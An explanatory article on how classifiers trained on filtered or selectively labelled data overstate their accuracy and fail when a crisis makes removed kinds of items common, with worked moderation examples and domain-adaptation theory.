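# How classifiers trained on filtered data lose accuracy in a crisis, and how to measure the loss

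## What a filtered training sample is and why a crisis tests it

A classifier is a computer program that sorts items into categories. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, hospitals may use them to identify patients who are developing sepsis, and social media companies may use them to find posts that break their rules. To build a classifier, developers usually collect examples, mark each one with its correct category (its label), and have an algorithm search for a rule that predicts an item's label from its features, such as the words in a message.

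Training a classifier depends on examples that resemble the items it will later classify, but developers often fail to get examples of some kinds of item. Moderators delete them, people decide not to write them, or nobody records their eventual labels. In ordinary times this may reduce accuracy very little, since the missing kinds are often rare. When a protest movement or an epidemic makes them common within days, the classifier has to label many items of kinds it rarely or never saw in training.

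### Training data and test data

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a textbook for courses at the University of Copenhagen, describes learning as selection from a set of candidate rules. The algorithm checks how well each rule does on labelled data and uses the result to estimate how well it would do on new data. The estimate is noisy because the data are a random sample. Seldin compares the problem to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen.

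To avoid mistaking luck for skill, developers set aside part of the labelled data before training and score the finished classifier on that part alone. This part is the held-out test set, and the share of it that the classifier gets right is its accuracy. The training and test data come from the same *training distribution*, the mix of items and labels from which the developers drew their examples, so the test score estimates accuracy on further items from that mix. If one in ten of the collected messages is about politics, the score estimates accuracy on messages with that same proportion of politics. Accuracy therefore depends on the test set as well as the classifier. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that rankings of models tend to survive a change of dataset, but accuracy figures do not, even when the datasets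 are similar.

### Three ways for items to go missing

A *filter* is any process, deliberate or not, that keeps some items out of the training data. The *removed region* consists of the kinds of items that the filter makes rare or absent in that data. For example, if moderators take down every post about a strike before anyone saves a copy, posts about the strike are the removed region.

Deletion is the plainest case, in which somebody removes an item before the developers collect it. Twitter's rules largely limited researchers to publishing tweet IDs, so anyone reusing a dataset had to download the tweets again, without those that had since become unavailable. Küpfer (2024), in *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions*, tried this in May 2023 with samples of up to 10,000 tweets from each of 16 political science datasets. On average, 78.34% of the tweets were still available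 in the ten datasets on ordinary subjects, compared with 36.02% in the six on sensitive subjects, such as hate speech and disinformation. These percentages are rough estimates of the *retention rate*, the probability that an item of a given kind survives the filter. Six datasets are not many, but the difference is large. Küpfer also examined one collection of violent tweets from around the 2020 US presidential election, of which less than a fifth remained. Twitter made over half of the removals there, and users made the rest by deleting tweets or by locking or closing their accounts.

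Other items are never created because people hold back. *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, an analysis of 3.9 million users over 17 days, found that 71% of them at least once wrote something and then did not share it. That is a percentage of users, so it can't be used to calculate how many messages were withheld. The study links self-censorship to the audience users have in mind, which for most of them is presumably friends and relatives. People have stronger reasons to keep quiet when the audience may include the police. Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, argues that Chinese citizens who censor themselves or switch to coded language leave the censors' own algorithms with fewer examples to learn from. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, discusses a study of Chinese censorship based on a similar claim. Self-censorship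 makes the data harder to repair than deletion does, because a deleted post may survive on a server or in somebody's archive.

Some items are also in the records without a label. A hospital has a file on every patient, but it knows the blood sodium only of those for whom a doctor ordered the test, so a developer who wants to predict test results can train and test only on those patients. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated this kind of filter in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, using 10,000 artificial cases and a model that truly caught 75% of the positive ones. Measured on the labelled cases alone, the model appeared to catch 85% when easy cases were more likely to have labels, and 63% when hard cases were. The filter can therefore make a classifier look either better or worse than it is. However, the developer still has the unlabelled files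 and can use them to see what sort of patient went untested.

### A test set that went through the same filter

For example, users of a messaging service might write 10,000 messages in an ordinary period. Of these, 9,000 are on ordinary topics, and 2% of them (180) break the service's rules. The other 1,000 are on a sensitive topic, and 60% of them (600) break the rules.

Now suppose that a filter removes every message on the sensitive topic before the developers take their sample. A classifier that lets every message through will be right about 98% of the remaining messages. Its measured accuracy will be about 98% whether the developers hold out a fifth of the sample or half of it at random, because the test set contains no messages on the sensitive topic. On all 10,000 messages, the same classifier is right about 8,820 on ordinary topics and 400 on the sensitive one, so its accuracy is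 92.2%, and it misses all 780 violations.

Real filters usually let more examples through than this, but experiments with partial removal give similar results. Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026), in *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance*, took balanced benchmark datasets and deleted 95% of one class from the training data, choosing examples by their features so that some regions lost far more than others. They left the test data intact. Classifiers trained on the reduced data scored higher than those trained on the complete data in regions that had lost little, but considerably worse on the whole population. When the test sets were drawn from the reduced data instead, as a developer would normally do, the scores overstated performance and favoured the methods that had fitted the remaining examples most closely, so a developer comparing methods this way might well choose the wrong one.

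A skewed test set can also lead a developer to fix the wrong fault. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) examines rain-forecasting models trained on data that deliberately over-represents wet weather, and compares one model's results on two German test sets from the same period. The model seemed to predict too little rain at every intensity on the test set with the same surplus of wet weather as the training data, but it predicted too much light rain on the representative one. A developer who trusted the skewed test would have added rain to forecasts that already had too much light rain.

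A bigger test set doesn't help either, because collecting more items through the same filter mainly makes the wrong answer look more precise. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) demonstrates this on a collection of conversations in which people graded language models' responses. In its samples, responses that the user had rejected appeared at about twice the rate of the others, but the estimates were computed as though the sampling had been random. The bias stayed as the samples grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

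Hosseininasab and Shugan prove that, in their setting, it is impossible to work out what the filter removed without information from outside the surviving data. In their bankruptcy example, small firms that fail often disappear from the records, while those that survive remain. Few small-firm bankruptcies in the records could therefore mean that small firms rarely fail, or that the records are missing many of those that did. To tell which, someone has to find out what happened to the missing firms.

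### What a crisis changes

*Status-quo data* are the items a classifier receives in ordinary times, before any filtering. In this example, they are all 10,000 messages, including the 1,000 on the sensitive topic. Where people hold back, the full data would also include the messages they decided not to send, so nobody ever has all of it. *Crisis data* are the items the classifier receives when an event makes the removed region common. Suppose protests break out and the sensitive topic grows from 10% to 40% of messages, while the share of violations within each topic stays the same.

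| Per 10,000 messages | Status quo | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| On ordinary topics | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Violations among these (2%) | 180 | 120 |
| On the sensitive topic | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Violations among these (60%) | 600 | 2,400 |
| All violations | 780 | 2,520 |

Violations more than triple, although a message on either topic is no more likely to break the rules than before. This is *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. Ulichney and Coston (2026) explain in *Beyond the Training Distribution* that a held-out test averages a model's errors over the old mix. If those errors are concentrated in kinds of input that later become common,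 performance in use can be much worse than the test suggested.

A crisis may also change the correct label for the same input, which many researchers call *concept shift*. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, Alim, Tamim and colleagues (2026) studied Facebook and YouTube comments during the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh, and they point out that a comment that seems positive at one moment can sound sarcastic after a major event. Filtering is largely irrelevant to this problem, because even a classifier trained on every message written before the event would not have learned the new meaning.

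A classifier's chances in the removed region depend on *overlap*, the condition that every kind of item met in use had some chance of appearing in the training data. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) call this condition common support in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*. They mention a sepsis model that its developers trained on data from three American health systems and that critics later faulted for doing poorly elsewhere. For that model, overlap would require that every kind of patient in the country could have turned up in one of the three systems. The criticism does not prove that this condition failed. In the messaging example, a filter destroys overlap if it removes every message on the sensitive topic. Letting a few through preserves overlap, though they may be too few to learn much from. Ulichney and Coston note that data can partly test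 for overlap. The assumption that the probability of each label given the input stays the same is harder to check, because nobody has labels from the new setting yet.

A classifier can lose accuracy in a crisis even when nobody has deliberately filtered its training data, so a filter shouldn't automatically be blamed for the whole loss. Alim and colleagues, who weren't studying filtering, trained a model called BanglaBERT to sort Bangladeshi comments into positive, neutral and negative. Its accuracy was 74.72% when the training and test comments were mixed at random from all phases of the uprising. When it was trained only on comments up to 5 August and tested on those from the rest of the month, its accuracy was some 20 points lower, at 53.70% in the first test period and 54.83% in the second. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the second arrangement also left fewer comments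 for training, and an internet blackout during the training period may itself have filtered the data.

The lazy rule from the messaging service illustrates the same point with simpler numbers. In the crisis, it correctly classifies 5,880 messages on ordinary topics and 1,600 on the sensitive one, so its accuracy falls from 92.2% to 74.8%. It would lose those 17.4 points whatever data its developers had used, because its output doesn't depend on the message. The filter made this poor rule look good enough to keep.

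Anyone who relies on such a classifier therefore needs to find out, before a crisis, how far its accuracy will fall and how much of that fall the filter will cause. To measure the filter's effect, they need to compare it with the same classifier trained on an equal number of messages sampled without the filter. If accuracy would fall just as far without the filter, restoring the missing messages will not prevent the fall.

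## Describing the filter and the shift it creates

To compare a classifier trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data, researchers first have to describe the filter precisely enough to apply it to a complete dataset. A usable description gives a retention rate for each kind of item, whereas "Moderators deleted political posts" is too vague.

In *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, Elmas (2023) used a method similar to Küpfer's, checking in October 2021 what share of archived tweets Twitter still supplied. The share was 61% for a random sample from 2020, 70% for tweets about the iPhone and 15% for tweets about the QAnon conspiracy theory. Account suspensions were the main cause of the losses.

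Survival rates by topic are a good start, but they don't show whether rule-breaking items survive the filter less often than harmless ones on the same topic. A full description therefore needs a survival rate for every combination of features and label.

### The selection formula

Let *x* stand for an item's features and *y* for its label. In the messaging example, *x* is the topic and *y* is whether the message breaks the rules. P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the features, such as the 60% chance that a message on the sensitive topic breaks the rules. P(kept | x, y) is the retention rate for items with those features and that label. A classifier trained on filtered data can learn only P(y | x, kept), the probability of each label among kept items with those features.

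By the definition of conditional probability, P(y | x, kept) equals P(y, kept | x) divided by P(kept | x). The numerator is the chance that an item with features *x* has label *y* and also survives, which is P(kept | x, y) times P(y | x). So:

P(y | x, kept) = P(kept | x, y) P(y | x) / P(kept | x)

The denominator is the average retention rate for items with features *x*, weighted by how common each label is among them. Matthias Hein uses this formula in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues.

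If every label has the same nonzero retention rate at a given *x*, the rates cancel and the label probabilities don't change, however many items the filter removes. Different rates distort the probabilities. With two labels, the odds of a violation among the kept items are the true odds multiplied by the retention rate for violations and divided by the rate for harmless messages. Keeping 10% of violations and all harmless messages therefore divides the odds by 10, as does keeping 1% of violations and 10% of harmless messages.

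If no violations on a topic survive the filter, the filtered data show a violation rate of 0% whether the true rate is 1% or 99%. Hein points out that the surviving data then provide no information about the true probability. If nothing at all survives, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

### Three filters on the same messages

Filter A, from the earlier example, removes every message on the sensitive topic. Filter B removes 90% of rule-breaking messages, whatever their topic. Filter C removes 90% of the rule-breaking messages on the sensitive topic and keeps everything else.

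| | No filter | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages kept | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,298 | 9,460 |
| On ordinary topics | 9,000 | 9,000 | 8,838 | 9,000 |
| Violations among these | 180 (2%) | 180 (2%) | 18 (0.2%) | 180 (2%) |
| On the sensitive topic | 1,000 | 0 | 460 | 460 |
| Violations among these | 600 (60%) | none left to count | 60 (13%) | 60 (13%) |

Under filter A, developers learn the correct 2% for ordinary topics but have no evidence on the sensitive topic. Their classifier extrapolates from messages about other topics when it assigns a probability to a sensitive message.

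Filters B and C both keep 10% of violations and all harmless messages on the sensitive topic. The average retention rate on that topic is 0.1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.46, so by the formula, violations make up 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.46, or 13%, of the remaining messages. A developer looking at those messages would conclude that most people discussing the topic follow the rules, when most of them break the rules.

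Filter B is the easier of these two to undo, because retention depends only on the label. It divides the odds of a violation by ten on every topic, but the sensitive topic still accounts for 77% of violations. Hein shows that a developer who knows the two retention rates can correct for such a filter by moving the cut-off for flagging a message, here from 50% to 9.1%. The classifier then flags messages on the sensitive topic (13%) but not those on ordinary topics (0.2%), as it would with the true rates of 60% and 2% at the usual cut-off. Developers sometimes apply a filter like B on purpose. In the same collection, Amos Storkey describes how they discard examples of a common class to balance it against a rare one. They can correct for this because they chose the rate themselves.

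The same repair fails under filter C. A developer who mistook C for B and multiplied the odds by ten on every topic would estimate the violation rate correctly for the sensitive topic, but would estimate it at 17% instead of 2% for ordinary topics. Describing C requires a separate rate for each topic and label.

Distorting a probability reduces accuracy only when it changes which label is more likely. A drop from 60% to 13% does this, but a drop from 2% to 0.2% doesn't.

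Actual removals can combine these patterns. Elmas found that on controversial topics, potentially harmful tweets survived about as often as tweets on those topics generally, presumably because suspending an account also removes its harmless tweets. On uncontroversial topics, harmful tweets survived significantly less often. Elmas identified harmful tweets using automatic scores for negative sentiment and hate speech, so any errors in those scores affect the comparison.

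Label distortion can also mislead developers once a crisis begins. If they trained on data from filter C and then label some crisis messages, they will see the violation rate on the sensitive topic rise from 13% to 60%. The true rate was 60% all along, but the rise looks like concept shift. Ulichney and Coston warn that hidden labels can produce this kind of apparent change.

### Where the theory came from

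Economists studied this problem long before machine learning researchers did. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) applies its method to women's labour supply, where wages are recorded only for women with jobs. Suppose having children affects whether a woman takes a job but not what employers would pay her. A regression on employed women alone may still show a link between children and pay, because mothers who took jobs differ from mothers who didn't. Heckman treated the effect of selection as a variable missing from the regression, which analysts could estimate and add.

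Zadrozny (2004) extended the study of this problem to classifiers in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*. In her view, Heckman's key insight was that we can correct a model by estimating each observation's chance of entering the sample, though his procedure worked only for linear regression.

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined the term "covariate shift" for the title of his 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. In comments at the end of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, he calls covariate shift only a special form of selection bias. A filter produces it when whether it keeps an example depends on the example's features and not on its label.

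Statisticians classify missing data by what the removal depends on. Data are *missing completely at random* if removal is unrelated to the features or the label, *missing at random* if it depends only on recorded features, and *not missing at random* if it depends on the missing value itself. Filter A falls under missing at random, and filters B and C under not missing at random. The term "missing at random" is misleading here, because filter A deletes a whole topic and leaves less evidence about it than B or C does. The category indicates whether the surviving labels are representative of similar examples. Checking whether any labels survive requires a separate test of overlap.

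The term "sample selection bias" is even less reliable. Zadrozny mostly uses it for removal that depends only on features, while Storkey reserves it for removal that depends on the label and calls the features-only case simple covariate shift. *Label-dependent removal* is a clearer name for filtering in which an item's chance of removal depends on its true label, even among items with the same features.

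The same filter can belong to different categories for different classifiers, because its category depends on which features the classifier receives. Suppose filter C removes messages that contain banned phrases. For a classifier that receives only the topic, removal depends on the label, since violations contain the phrases more often. For a classifier that reads the full text, removal depends only on the features, because two messages with identical wording have the same chance of survival. Zadrozny therefore advises developers to include every variable that influenced selection, such as the information doctors use to choose patients for a treatment. Using the full text gives the classifier undistorted probabilities for the messages that survive, but it replaces label-dependent removal with a failure of overlap, because the classifier has no examples containing a banned phrase.

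### Selective labels

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) gives each item two indicators, one for whether it entered the dataset and one for whether anybody observed its label. Both are needed because some items, like the hospital's untested patients, are in the dataset without an observed label.

The *selective labels* problem arises when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes we can observe. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and an employer learns how applicants perform only if it hires them. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that this complicates evaluation because the data come from the same decision process that the new system is supposed to improve.

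The selection formula still applies, with "labelled" in place of "kept". If a loan officer decides only from income and credit history, and the bank has both on file, approved and rejected applicants with the same file would repay at the same rate. Ulichney and Coston assume this, which makes the outcomes missing at random. But if the officer also relied on an unrecorded impression from an interview, the approved applicants may be better risks than their files suggest. A strict cut-off on credit score causes a different problem, because nobody below it has a label.

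Selective labels can also keep a filter in place after its original cause has disappeared. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) simulates a system that collects labels only for the people it approves. The initial training data contained no positive outcomes from one group, which made up 15% of the population. The model rejected everyone in that group, so it never received a label that could correct it, and the group's approval rate stayed at zero through every round of retraining.

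### Questions to ask of a real filter

The first step in describing a real filter is to find out what rule or score removed the items. For language models, this is often hard. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and identified eight approaches to keeping harmful text out of training data, including word lists, toxicity classifiers and lists of blocked websites. Most of the developers had not released their filtering scripts.

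A general description of a filter is a poor substitute for its rule, because a phrase like "cleaning the data" could apply to filters with very different effects. The same researchers ran seven filters on ordinary web pages. One word list removed 4.2% of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3% of those that named Western men. A filter that kept only text resembling a reference collection of web pages removed 33.1% of the sentences that named Western women and 44.6% of those that named Western men.

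If the filter uses a score, the threshold matters as much as the choice of score. A developer who removes everything with a toxicity score above 0.5 removes a wider range of examples than one who removes everything above 0.9, but both could truthfully report using the same tool.

The filter's errors need recording too, because its error rates and retention rates are largely the same numbers. A filter that misses 10% of violations has a retention rate of 10% for violations. Filter C, as defined here, never removes a harmless message. If it also wrongly removed 20% of the 400 harmless messages on the sensitive topic, 380 messages on that topic would remain, and the share of violations among them would be 15.8% instead of 13%. Some filters depend on the label only by accident. Storkey gives the example of people who discard the illegible characters from a handwriting collection. If some characters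 are more often illegible than others, this removes more examples of those characters.

A complete log of the removed items, even one without labels, makes the filter much easier to describe, because the retention rate for each kind of item can be found by counting. In *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) divide each kind's count in the labelled sample by its count in the full collection, and use the result to give under-represented items more weight in training.

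Finally, people may have changed what they wrote because they knew about the filter. Suppose they reworded 300 rule-breaking messages on the sensitive topic to appear to be about something ordinary. The ordinary topics now have 9,300 messages, of which 480 (5.2%) are violations. No retention rate can describe that change, because a filter can only remove messages and the ordinary topics have gained some. Anyone who suspects such rewording has to estimate it separately, for example by comparing messages from before and after people learned of the filter.

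### Which assumptions data can test

Developers who have a log of everything the filter processed can test for overlap by looking for kinds of item that appear in the log but never in the training data. In a small sample, a kind may be missing by chance. If the filter keeps 1% of items of some kind, there is a 37% probability that it keeps none of 100 such items. Without a log, developers may not know which kinds to look for.

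The same log can't show whether removal depended on the label, even when combined with the labels of the messages that survived. Suppose it lists 1,000 unlabeled messages on the sensitive topic, and 460 of them reached the training data, where 60 were labeled as violations. Filter C produces these figures when 60% of all messages on the topic are violations. But a filter that removes 54% of the topic's messages at random would produce the same figures, on average, if only 13% were violations.

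The log limits the true share of violations to between 6%, if none of the 540 missing messages were violations, and 60%, if all of them were. That range is too wide to help much in deciding what to flag, but labelling a sample of the removed messages would narrow it quickly. Under filter C, every message in the sample would be a violation, whereas under random removal about 13% would be. The assumption can therefore be tested if someone can recover and label removed messages.

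When nobody can, analysts have to assume something about the removal. In *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics*, Takada and Izumi (2025) used a private employment agency's records to estimate how many people in Japan got a pay rise of more than 10% when they changed jobs. The agency's clients were about 31 on average, compared with about 40 for job changers in the official survey, and 79% had degrees, compared with 35%. Takada and Izumi thought the recorded attributes were too few to explain who used the agency, so they did not rely on covariate shift alone. They assumed that, for people with the same attributes, the true probability of a pay rise was a constant multiple of the probability in the agency's records.

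That may be reasonable for Japanese job changers, but it would be wrong for the messaging service, even under filter B. Filter B treats violations the same way on sensitive and ordinary topics, but the true share of violations is 4.6 times the filtered share on the sensitive topic and 9.8 times on ordinary topics.

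## Why accuracy falls when the removed items return

Suppose the removed region makes up a share *q* of the items a classifier receives. Its accuracy is then a weighted average:

accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy outside the region + q × accuracy inside it

If an event raises *q* and the two accuracies on the right stay the same, subtraction gives the loss:

fall in accuracy = rise in q × (accuracy outside − accuracy inside)

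Accuracy therefore falls a lot only when a region grows a lot and the classifier does much worse inside it than outside. At the messaging service, the sensitive topic's share of messages grows by 30 percentage points. A classifier that got 98% of ordinary messages right and every sensitive message wrong would lose 29.4 points of accuracy, while one that did equally well on both would lose none.

The second formula fails if the accuracies themselves change, either through concept shift or because the mix of messages within the region changes. If the protests bring a kind of sensitive message that was rare even within the topic, an analyst has to split the region further and apply the formula to each part.

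### Filter C in numbers

Filter C, which removes most violations on the sensitive topic, leaves a violation rate of 2% on ordinary topics and 13% on the sensitive one. A classifier that picks the more likely label for each topic will therefore label every message harmless. This is the lazy rule from the first example, but here it results from a reasonable training procedure.

| | Filtered test set | Unfiltered status quo | Crisis |
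|---|---|---|---|
| Share on the sensitive topic | 4.9% | 10% | 40% |
| Accuracy on ordinary topics | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Accuracy on the sensitive topic | 87% | 40% | 40% |
| Overall accuracy | 97.5% | 92.2% | 74.8% |

The formula gives an accuracy loss of 0.3 × (98 − 40), or 17.4 points, between the status quo and the crisis. A classifier trained on unfiltered data would flag the sensitive topic and be correct on 60% of it, so its accuracy would also fall, but by less.

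The filtered test set overstates accuracy for two reasons. It contains too few sensitive messages, and those that remain are unusually easy for the classifier because the filter removed most of the ones it would get wrong. The second problem matters more here. Raising the sensitive share from 4.9% to 10% lowers accuracy only from 97.5% to 96.9%, and restoring the missing violations lowers it by another 4.7 points. A developer who foresaw the crisis and reweighted the filtered test set to 40% sensitive messages would predict an accuracy of 93.6%, almost 19 points too high.

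### How much removal it takes

Light filtering may not change the classifier's decisions. Of the 1,000 sensitive messages in ordinary times, 600 break the rules and 400 don't. If the filter removes 190 violations, 410 remain, which is still more than 400, so the classifier flags every message on the topic. If it removes 210, only 390 remain, and the classifier lets them all through. The decision changes once the filter has removed more than a third of the violations. Accuracy then drops from 60% to 40% on the topic and from 82.8% to 74.8% in the crisis, and removing another 300 violations doesn't lower either figure further.

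More generally, let *p* be the true share of violations on a topic, with *p* above one half, and suppose all harmless messages survive. The decision flips when the retention rate for violations falls below (1 − p)/p. If 51% of messages on a topic break the rules, removing 4% of the violations is enough, but the flip lowers accuracy on that topic by only 2 points. If 90% break the rules, the filter has to remove 89% of the violations, and the flip lowers accuracy by 80 points. So a light filter changes only close decisions, while a heavy one like filter C can also reverse decisions on topics where violations are a large majority. With hundreds of topics, the flips happen at different retention rates, and overall accuracy may seem to decline smoothly.

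*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) describes the same effect in a model of decisions such as hiring and lending. The filter randomly discards some of the positive examples from a disadvantaged group and keeps everything else. In one illustration, the best possible rule is wrong about a third of the time, and the filter keeps a third of the group's positives. Among the people in the group whom that rule would accept, filtering changes the ratio of positives to negatives from 2:1 to 2:3, so the rule with the fewest errors on the remaining data rejects everyone in the group.

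They also identify an exception when the best rule makes no errors. Everyone that rule would accept is a positive, so removing most of them cannot leave a majority of negatives in that group. Given enough data, an algorithm will still find the right rule. The flip therefore depends on the classifier being unable to distinguish items with different labels, as when it receives only the topic.

The threshold applies to accuracy, but even the first removal distorts the classifier's probabilities. This affects any service that uses them directly, for example to decide which messages its moderators read first.

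### What the classifier fails to learn

So far, the only error filter C has caused is a base rate that is too low, which a developer who knew the true rate could correct. Classifiers that read the full text can lose more than an accurate base rate, because they also need examples to learn how violations differ from harmless messages.

Suppose the wording of sensitive messages would let a well-trained classifier label 90% of them correctly. By the formula, it would lose only 2.4 points in the crisis. But to reach 90%, it might have to learn a coded phrase that appears in 12 of the 600 violations. Filter C keeps each of those 12 with a probability of 10%, so on average about one survives, and there is a 28% chance that none does. Correcting the base rate raises the estimated probability of a violation for every sensitive message, but it doesn't restore the lost examples or show which messages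 break the rules.

Under filter A, no sensitive messages survive, and the classifier's behaviour on them depends on something other than the training data. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, work out what that is for logistic regression, a method that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Training starts from some initial weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error. If the training inputs vary only in some directions (they lie in a subspace *W* of all possible inputs), the final weights are

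final weights = w* + the part of the initial weights perpendicular to W

where *w\** depends only on the training data and lies within *W*. The data completely determine the classifier's behaviour on inputs within *W*. Outside it, the starting point matters as well.

For example, let one feature equal 1 if a message is on the sensitive topic and 0 otherwise. This feature is 0 in every training example under filter A. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so this feature's weight never changes. If the weight started at zero, the classifier treats a sensitive message like an ordinary message with the same other features. If it started at a random number, the classifier adds that number to the score of every sensitive message.

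Large neural networks' predictions on unfamiliar inputs seem to be less arbitrary than this. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets, one of them text, and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The predictions tended to drift towards a constant, usually close to the best guess possible without looking at the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each label in the training data. Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the networks' internal signals, which get weaker on unfamiliar inputs, so that the fixed constants in the later layers largely determine the output. There are exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network, and the researchers say they can't yet predict exactly when the pattern will hold.

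If a network trained under filter A follows this pattern, it will estimate that each sensitive message has roughly a 2% chance of breaking the rules, because 2% of its training messages did. It will then let all the sensitive messages through, and its accuracy in the crisis will be 74.8%, the same as under filter C.

### Confidence that stays high

Kang and colleagues regard the drift towards label frequencies as a kind of caution, and it is one when the labels are fairly balanced. In the removed region, a network trained on ten equally common categories would end up giving each a probability of 10%, and this low confidence would warn its operators. But at the messaging service, 98% of the messages that survive filter A are harmless. A network that falls back on this frequency will be 98% confident that a sensitive message is harmless, and it will be right 40% of the time.

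Filter C has a similar effect. The classifier is 87% confident that each sensitive message is harmless, because 87% of the sensitive messages that survived the filter were harmless. On the filtered test set, its average confidence equals its accuracy, 97.5%, so it would pass a calibration check. From the status quo to the crisis, its average confidence falls by 3.3 points, from 96.9% to 93.6%, while its accuracy falls by 17.4 points. Operators monitoring confidence could easily mistake such a small change for noise.

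### Why more data from the same filter doesn't help

A bigger sample reduces the error that comes from chance but not the error that comes from filtering. With the 460 sensitive messages that survive filter C, a developer would estimate the violation rate at 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 16%. With a hundred times as many, the interval would narrow to between 12.7% and 13.4%. The true rate of 60% is far outside both intervals. Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data, and their classifier still rejects the whole group. Under filter A, a hundred times as much data would contain more ordinary messages but still no sensitive ones.

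More data does help if the filter ignores the label and lets some of every kind of item through. A filter that keeps 1% of sensitive messages at random leaves 10 of every 1,000. Collecting a hundred times as much data would yield 1,000 sensitive messages, about 60% of them violations, which is as good as having no filter on the original sample. So developers need to know whether their filter works this way before paying for a larger collection.

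### A bound on the error

The theory of *domain adaptation* deals with classifiers that learn from one distribution, the source, and work on another, the target. Here the source is the filtered data and the target is the crisis data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove an upper limit on the target error of any rule that a learning algorithm might choose from a given set. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

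target error ≤ source error + ½D + 4√[(2v log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

The source error is the rule's error on filtered data. For the classifier trained under filter C, this is 2.5%.

*D* is the divergence between the two distributions, measured on unlabelled samples. Any two rules in the set disagree on some share of source items and some share of target items, and ½D is the largest difference between those shares for any pair. The rules "allow everything" and "flag the sensitive topic" disagree on 4.9% of filtered messages and 40% of crisis messages, so ½D is 35.1 points. In practice, researchers approximate such divergences by training another classifier to tell source items from target items. The better it separates them, the larger the divergence.

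The square root accounts for sampling error in that measurement. Here *m* is the number of unlabelled items in each sample, and *v* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of rules is. For rules that assign one label to each of two topics, *v* is 2. At 95% confidence, this term adds about 26 points with 10,000 messages from each period and about 3 points with a million.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the set can achieve. Flagging the sensitive topic gives errors of 6.1% on the filtered data and 17.2% in the crisis, for a total of 23.3%. Allowing everything gives a total of 27.7%, so λ is 23.3%. If λ is large, no rule in the set does well on both distributions, and training on source data is unlikely to produce a good rule for the target.

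Without the allowance for chance, the limit is 61%. The classifier's real error in the crisis is 25.2%, so the limit is correct but too loose to serve as a forecast. It is more useful for identifying what can go wrong. More data shrinks the square-root term and may help an algorithm find a rule with a lower source error, but it doesn't reduce the true divergence or λ. Unlabelled crisis messages are enough to estimate the divergence, but calculating λ requires labels from the crisis.

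### What no algorithm can guarantee

The bound applies to whatever rule an algorithm picks, and studying the unlabelled crisis messages does not, in general, let an algorithm avoid the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves this by considering three conditions: covariate shift, a small divergence and a small λ. Covariate shift with only one of the other two does not guarantee success. For any algorithm, and any number of labelled source items and unlabelled target items, there is a case in which the algorithm has at least an even chance of being wrong on at least half the target items. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough, and also assuming covariate shift adds nothing.

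The proof relies on pairs of situations that give the algorithm identical data. For example, two messaging services can have the same messages and the same filter A, while every sensitive message breaks the rules at one service and none does at the other. Their filtered training data and unlabelled crisis messages are then identical. A classifier that misclassifies 30% of sensitive messages at one service must misclassify 70% at the other. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so the classifier gets at least half of the sensitive messages wrong at one of the services. λ can be small at both, since each has a rule that would do well before and during the crisis, but the data don't show which rule that is.

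A small divergence isn't enough either. In another construction, the source items are at the odd-numbered positions on a line and all have one label, while the target items are at the even-numbered positions and all have the other. No simple cut-off separates source from target, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no position has different labels in the two sets. Yet a rule learned from the source is wrong about almost every target item.

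Overlap between the source and the target isn't enough for the algorithm to succeed. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues leave overlap out of their examples for clarity, but they point out that giving each target item a very small weight in the source would restore it without changing the results. This is because a training sample of ordinary size would almost certainly contain none of those items.

An algorithm also cannot safely reweight the training data to resemble the target. The same researchers describe two tasks with similar divergence and λ. With large samples, reweighting lowers the target error from 100% to nearly zero in one task and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other.

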